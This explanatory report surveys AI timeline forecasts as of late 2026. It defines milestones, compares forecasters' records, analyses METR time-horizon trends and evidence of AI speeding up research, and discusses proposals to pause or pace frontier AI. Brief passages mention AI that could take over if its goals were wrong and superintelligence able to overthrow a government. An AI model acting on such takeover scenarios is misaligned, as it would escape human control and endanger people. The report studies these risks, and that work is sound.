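# Are AI timelines longer than often assumed, and would slowing AI development help?

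## What do "transformative AI", "timeline" and "slowing down" mean?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. For decades these forecasts mainly interested specialists, but by late 2026 they had become a matter of public policy. Many people who work on AI expect systems to match or beat top human experts within about three years, and some of them want to slow AI development before that happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. Other people think the three-year estimate is wrong, or that slowing down would do harm.

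"More than three years away" means after December 2029, counting from December 2026. It is harder to specify which event is being predicted, because people in this debate use similar words for quite different events.

### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something smaller. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world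 wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and diplomacy, and electricity changed daily life across the whole economy, but neither altered the nature of civilisation as farming and mechanised industry did. On that account, AI that mattered only as much as electricity would not meet Karnofsky's definition.

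This definition is based on AI's effects, so no test score can satisfy it. Karnofsky also gave a longer version, meant to be easier to judge, that is partly about ability. Under that version, AI can qualify by being able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Such a system could exist while people still held all of those jobs. Later writing has the same ambiguity. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers several possible thresholds, including AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Those two could be many years apart. The definition by effect is safer for arguing about dates, so "transformative AI" has that sense from here on.

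Two milestones of AI ability come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines it as the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. An earlier definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, required a system that could replace the field's best human researcher, work faster, and be cheap enough for a company to run many copies. Neither definition requires a SAR to be good at law or medicine.

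Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Lifland and colleagues equate with the ability to automate all white-collar work. This definition most closely matches the popular claim that AI will beat top experts within three years. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "far" as a gap between a superintelligence and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

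Many forecasters expect these milestones to come close together because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, speeding up further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company is "not there yet". In September 2026, Amodei used it more loosely for AI's growing part in building the next generation, and thought this had already started.

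Even the people who defined these milestones are unsure how quickly a SAR would lead to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, it can take as little as a few months, but the acceleration can also stop, so that developers need more computing power to make further progress.

The economy may lag behind all of this because diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms, institutions and daily life, takes time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity are often thought to raise productivity only after they have partly matured and people have developed many complementary inventions. So a SAR could exist in a laboratory years before output or employment looked unusual. Economic change could also come first. Karnofsky pointed out that AI might transform the world through a few abilities, for instance by speeding up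 science, while remaining worse than people at much else.

Which date matters depends on what a person is worried about. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with a particular ability, its impact on the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone who fears losing control of AI cares most about the point of no return, which could pass before any revolution showed up in the economic statistics. Someone planning a career or a pension has more reason to care about diffusion.

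### Timelines as probability distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution rather than a single date. It assigns each future year some chance that the milestone arrives then. People usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they think the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. These distributions tend to have a long right tail, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be decades away. The mode, which is the single most likely year, therefore tends to come before the median.

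In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in the year they then thought most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. According to Forethought's essay, many media outlets had reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

The median also leaves out much of a forecast. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author, published a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that the wait would exceed 25 years. "Four years" would have been a poor summary of this distribution. He has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape is typical. Ord concludes that "the world could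 change within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" can both be true on one distribution. That holds only while the distribution is broad. A forecaster who thinks the latest evidence has largely settled the matter should have a narrow one, and then the two statements start to conflict.

Forecasts often carry a condition as well. Lifland and colleagues give theirs "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This lets forecasters estimate where the technology is heading without also guessing what governments and companies will choose to do about it, which requires different evidence. The condition also means that a forecast isn't proved wrong if it persuades people to slow down.

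The table uses invented numbers from an imaginary forecaster to show how much these distinctions matter. The forecaster makes these estimates in December 2026 and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of December 2029 | Chance of arriving later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 2028 | 60% | 40% |
| TED-AI | 2030 | 45% | 55% |
| Economic transformation | 2036 | 10% | 90% |

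This forecaster can truthfully say that superhuman AI, meaning the SAR, is probably coming soon. They can also truthfully say they are 90% sure that transformative AI is more than three years away. They think TED-AI is slightly more likely than not to take more than three years, but a government that relaxed on hearing "after 2029" would be ignoring a 45% chance that it arrives earlier. Two journalists could therefore quote this forecaster accurately and report opposite conclusions about timelines.

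Now suppose the same person thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious deliberate slowdown, and that it would cut the chance of a SAR by the end of 2029 from 60% to 20%. Their overall chance of a SAR by then is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Their median has moved from 2028 to the end of 2029, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

### Measures of progress

Forecasters get many of their dates by extending measured trends. The best-known measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model completes it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators time people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fit a curve of the model's success rate against those times and find where it crosses 50%. An eight-hour horizon therefore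 does not mean that a model works alone for eight hours, or that it can do a day of anybody's job.

A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes one, compares it to an IQ test and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to one 2024 model and 150 to one 2025 model, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores. Anthropic keeps its own version.

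Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes a researcher's own work. AI progress as a whole usually speeds up by less, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

Using any of these measures to predict when a milestone will arrive requires assuming what level of the measure corresponds to it, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree by years about the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

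### Four things called slowing down

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general models at a given time). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. He was responding to Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

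Amodei supports pacing, which limits how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. Companies keep training models but take time to align them (make them reliably behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pacing and pausing are less distinct than the two camps suggest, because a laboratory that kept to its limit would have to stop if that ability stalled before the milestone.

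A limit on automated AI research is narrower and aims at recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones, though customers could in principle use it. Others would cap the computing power used for AI research and development.

Slower deployment holds back the release or use of a system that already exists, while research inside the company can continue. News reports sometimes confuse it with pacing. For example, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described Amodei's September essay as a call to slow the "rollout" of powerful tools, but the essay is mainly about how fast the models improve.

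These policies affect different milestones. Slower deployment would mostly postpone economic transformation and might have little effect on when a SAR arrives. A limit on automated research directly affects the timing of the SAR and TED-AI. The size of the delay also depends on a policy's details. Lifland estimates that delaying one major training run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

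### Two separate questions

Whether somebody should intervene in AI development is a judgement about risks, benefits and what is feasible, and a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive without intervention does not settle it. Lifland expects a SAR in 2027 and wants a pause, while Amodei thinks fully autonomous self-improvement may be possible in the near future and rejects one. Someone who expects transformative AI in twenty years might still want to start on international limits now because treaties are slow, and someone who expects superintelligence next year might oppose any limit as unenforceable.

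The two questions can also be confused in hindsight. If governments imposed a long pause in 2027 and a SAR arrived in 2035, the date would not show that people who had predicted in 2026 that it would arrive in 2035 were right about the technology.

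## What do forecasters now expect, and how accurate have they been?

The people who expect AI to match or beat top human experts within about three years are mostly those who build frontier models or follow them closely. The median forecast from a large standing panel of AI experts is more than two decades. Both groups raised their expectations of AI over the past year, and enough time has passed to check some of their older forecasts.

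### Forecasts made during 2026

Many forecasters revised their AI timelines in November 2026 after METR reported on how fast research inside Anthropic is advancing. Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, called that report the biggest influence on their new forecast. In August, the acceleration that METR's estimates imply had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why they hadn't already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

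The table below draws on forecasts from several other people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave his in an interview covered by Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, defends his own forecast in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and a prominent sceptic of short timelines, discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026) gives estimates posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place.

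The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Both collect forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what human minds can do. The table also includes Toby Ord, from the Forethought essay.

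| Forecaster | Milestone | Date made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | 10 Nov 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 10 Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | 18 Nov 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Nov 2026 | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | Superintelligence | 24 Nov 2026 | Expected by 2030 |
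| Valentine | TED-AI | 29 Nov 2026 | About 20% by the end of 2027; probably within three years |
| Erdil | AI rapidly improving itself without extra chips | 27 Nov 2026 | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | 27 Nov 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI | July 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP experts | AGI | Apr–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
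| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | Apr–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Early 2026 | Median 2038 |

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Valentine's post lists deliberately unoriginal opinions that the author expected most LessWrong readers to share, so it is good evidence of what people in this circle take for granted. The first opinion is that TED-AI will probably arrive within three years. Some investors talk in similar terms. The venture investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". But Benaich didn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be scored.

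Erdil's forecast has also changed. Early in 2026, Forethought gave his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. The 2040 in the table is for what Patel calls "full automation", so the change may be larger than five years if that includes physical work. Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely within three years. Erdil puts it at 10–20%, which is still high for someone with a median of 2040.

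In 2025, Patel gave a median forecast of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. He now expects superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, in 2030.

The LEAP experts gave a much later date than the others. Their survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires less skill than TED-AI, which must beat the top experts, but adds a price limit. The LEAP experts were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. These details might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly twenty.

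The 2050 median also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, but this is only a rough calculation because they are medians from separate questions. The survey closed on 11 May, six months before the METR report, so the panel's views may have changed since.

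Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AI's effects, using a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Transformative AI has to matter more than electricity did, so a forecast of level 9 or above comes close to a forecast of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of level 10, or about 35% for level 9 or above. Superforecasters gave about 32%. Ord's forecast is a little earlier, with a median of 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Forecasters asked about something like transformative AI therefore mostly put it well beyond December 2029, though none had seen the evidence from the second half of 2026.

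### How the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts

Kokotajlo has at different times given 2027 as his date for four different events, so it is easy to misread his record.

According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast around 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. When work on *AI 2027* began in the summer of 2024, 2027 was also his median for an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress as AI improves itself. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027, still his most likely year, partly because it "would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The same post suggests treating the scenario as faster than roughly 80% of possible outcomes.

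In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought this forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because new models had impressed Kokotajlo and partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. They also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, and he gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, he and his co-authors all said a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

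Kokotajlo's January date was later than 2027 and was for automating coding. His November date is 2027, but for automating AI research as a whole, which is harder. The fairest comparison is between forecasts of the same milestone, and his date for an automated coder moved about two years earlier between January and August. TED-AI is the milestone closest to his original forecast about remote jobs. The group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so 2027 is again a reasonable guess at his median for TED-AI.

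Eli Lifland, the lead author of the November update, changed his mind even more abruptly. His median for an automated coder was early 2032 in January and mid-2030 in April. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Less than three months later, he expected a SAR in 2027. A SAR can do everything an automated coder can and more, so his forecast for a SAR must have moved at least two years earlier. The METR report may well justify that large a change. Still, a forecast that changed so much in one autumn could change again, and his August distribution was already wide enough to include 2027.

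Other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked people who had published at least two forecasts for roughly that milestone. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved to an earlier date. According to the article, good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update next, because if they could, they would make the change now. These people also read the same evidence and each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

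In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) says his earlier explanation of why timelines were lengthening may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. In January, he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July, he could imagine it happening in 2027 and thought 2028 was plausible, but he still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

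### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checks 18 months of forecasts against what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts also underestimated it but came closer. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

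| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
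| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers (December 2024) | Median about 2054 | September 2026 |

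Todd forecast higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also says he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% takes it from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a gain of only two points. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track, and may have been too optimistic about revenue.

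Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median forecast was off by about 28 years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert still gave only a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Valentine cautions against generalising from this, because proofs suit current training methods extremely well and AI's abilities are very uneven.

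Forecasters' errors about AI progress in 2025 went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals and enthusiasts, forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of open-ended machine learning problems. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high on fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%).

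The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in 2022. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so this result may not conflict with Todd's ranking for AI.

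### What the misses say about later dates

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust unexplained predictions that benchmark progress will slow. They are much weaker evidence about when TED-AI will arrive, and weaker still about economic transformation.

Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the rest expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two halves were about equally accurate on the questions for 2025, with a slight and statistically insignificant edge for those with longer timelines. A key disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, for example, was how closely benchmark scores track progress towards such machines, so you can't use correct benchmark forecasts to decide which of them to believe about 2030.

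AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. This is also a weak test of the cautious forecasts, because hardly anyone with short timelines expected such effects by 2026 either, and someone who expects economic transformation in 2038 can't be proved wrong for years.

Revenue is closer to real usefulness than a test score because it measures what customers will pay, but it is harder to interpret. Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Yet even $100 billion a year is small beside the world economy, and high revenue can coexist with full employment. A few Metaculus users seem to expect both. In June 2026, nine of them gave a 70% chance that the top two AI companies would have combined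 revenue of over $1 trillion a year in 2030. Eleven gave only a 6% chance that employment in US finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any month before then. With so few forecasters, these numbers are better evidence of how people think than of what will happen.

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it predicted many different things. In August, the team behind it estimated that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario, up from about 65% in an earlier comparison. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the earlier figure because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The measure that matters most to the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team's own estimate of that was only 17% of what it had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that this speedup was five months ahead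 of the scenario. Either the speedup changed extremely fast or nobody can measure it well yet, and an average across many kinds of prediction hides both possibilities.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by extrapolating straight lines on graphs, and that this helps much less with politics or the economy, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

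### Forecasts that were too fast

In July 2023 the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI was January 2026, two and a half years away, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By July 2026 the median was September 2027, still fourteen months away. The estimate is also volatile, having moved nine months earlier, from June 2028, since June 2026.

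Some well-known people did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent claims and had settled five by September 2026. It marked only one correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked the other four wrong. Geoffrey Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei said it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

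Five claims chosen for their prominence can't establish an error rate, and some of the failures look more like delays. In July 2026, Wiblin cited Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Programmers had also started handing substantial projects to AI agents in December 2025, so Altman's prediction arguably came true only weeks late. But the one successful prediction was about an exam, while three of the four failures were about AI taking over people's work. People who underestimated AI also did so mostly on tests.

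Benaich's record is more mixed. Lee reports that Benaich scored two of his own ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so he will have to decide afterwards what it meant.

People who bet on slow progress have also embarrassed themselves. Valentine mentions an old public offer to bet against anyone with short timelines, and argues that if TED-AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, this should discredit AI researchers no more than that offer discredited the people who made it.

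Amodei's longer-range forecasts are harder to judge. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and that a year and eight months later it was still two to three years away. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", and a month later that something similar would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Those dates haven't passed yet. Todd found that what company leaders forecast takes between one and three times as long as they predict. If the same is true of Amodei's January 2025 forecast, it points to some time between 2026 and the end of 2033. Todd derived that rule from claims about the next few months, and it may not hold over several years. Even if it does, the range extends well to either side of December 2029.

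## What is the evidence for transformative AI within three years?

Past forecasts leave December 2029 well inside the plausible range, so the case for an earlier date has to come from measurements of AI itself. People who make this case usually argue that AI will soon take over AI research, and that the systems this research produces will quickly transform the economy. Most of their evidence is therefore about software, mathematics and machine learning, and much of it comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

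### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest time horizons. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this model's successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The old set had few very long tasks, and METR had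 more often guessed how long people would need for those. November's figure was close to Cotra's original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

The usual way to get a date from this trend is to ask when models will complete a year of work. Suppose a work year is 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the trend holds, models will complete half of all year-long tasks of this kind by about September 2028. After another year at the same rate, they would complete half of those that take ten work years.

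The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every six and a half months, they would reach year-long tasks in spring 2030. To do so by the end of 2029, they would have to double at least every six months. So this argument depends on much of the recent speed-up lasting.

The extrapolation is much less sensitive to errors in the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task, treats that average as exact, and leaves out everyone who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons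 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

It is harder to know how well task length measures difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the small rise in difficulty before that point can't explain their recent progress. But it shows that the rate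 at which difficulty rises can change, and it could change again somewhere between 27 and 2,000 hours.

A year of work also includes decisions that no program can score. METR tested models on a few of these. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models improved on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

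This gap may exist because developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell immediately whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI ability and found acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

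### Research tasks and famous proofs

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks for the company's own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

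Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, and it understates the progress if researchers also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But a success rate of nearly half on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of a few hours, not 27 hours. Naam (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the stricter standard of the task length that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

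A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Adding that to the 22 months above moves the projected date for year-long tasks from September 2028 to spring 2030, even if performance on real research improves as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than that between June and October, so the delay could be longer. But four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and a company's mix of tasks can change a lot in that time.

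Mathematics is the best evidence that AI can go well beyond human experts where a computer can check the answer. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, and Anthropic's AI, Claude, did much of the rest. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

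In October, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input.

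Experts had spent far more than 27 hours on each of these problems, so a 27-hour time horizon is clearly not a limit on what a model can do. The results also make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence of how often AI succeeds, because the public sees the proofs that worked and not the failed attempts. A laboratory can try a proof thousands of times and keep the one that passes the checker. This method only partly suits AI research. A training run ends with a measurable score, but each attempt uses expensive chips and may take weeks.

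### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI research, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. The best evidence of such a speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Before then, the public had to rely almost entirely on what AI companies said about themselves.

METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out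 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much this number depends on the method.

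| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

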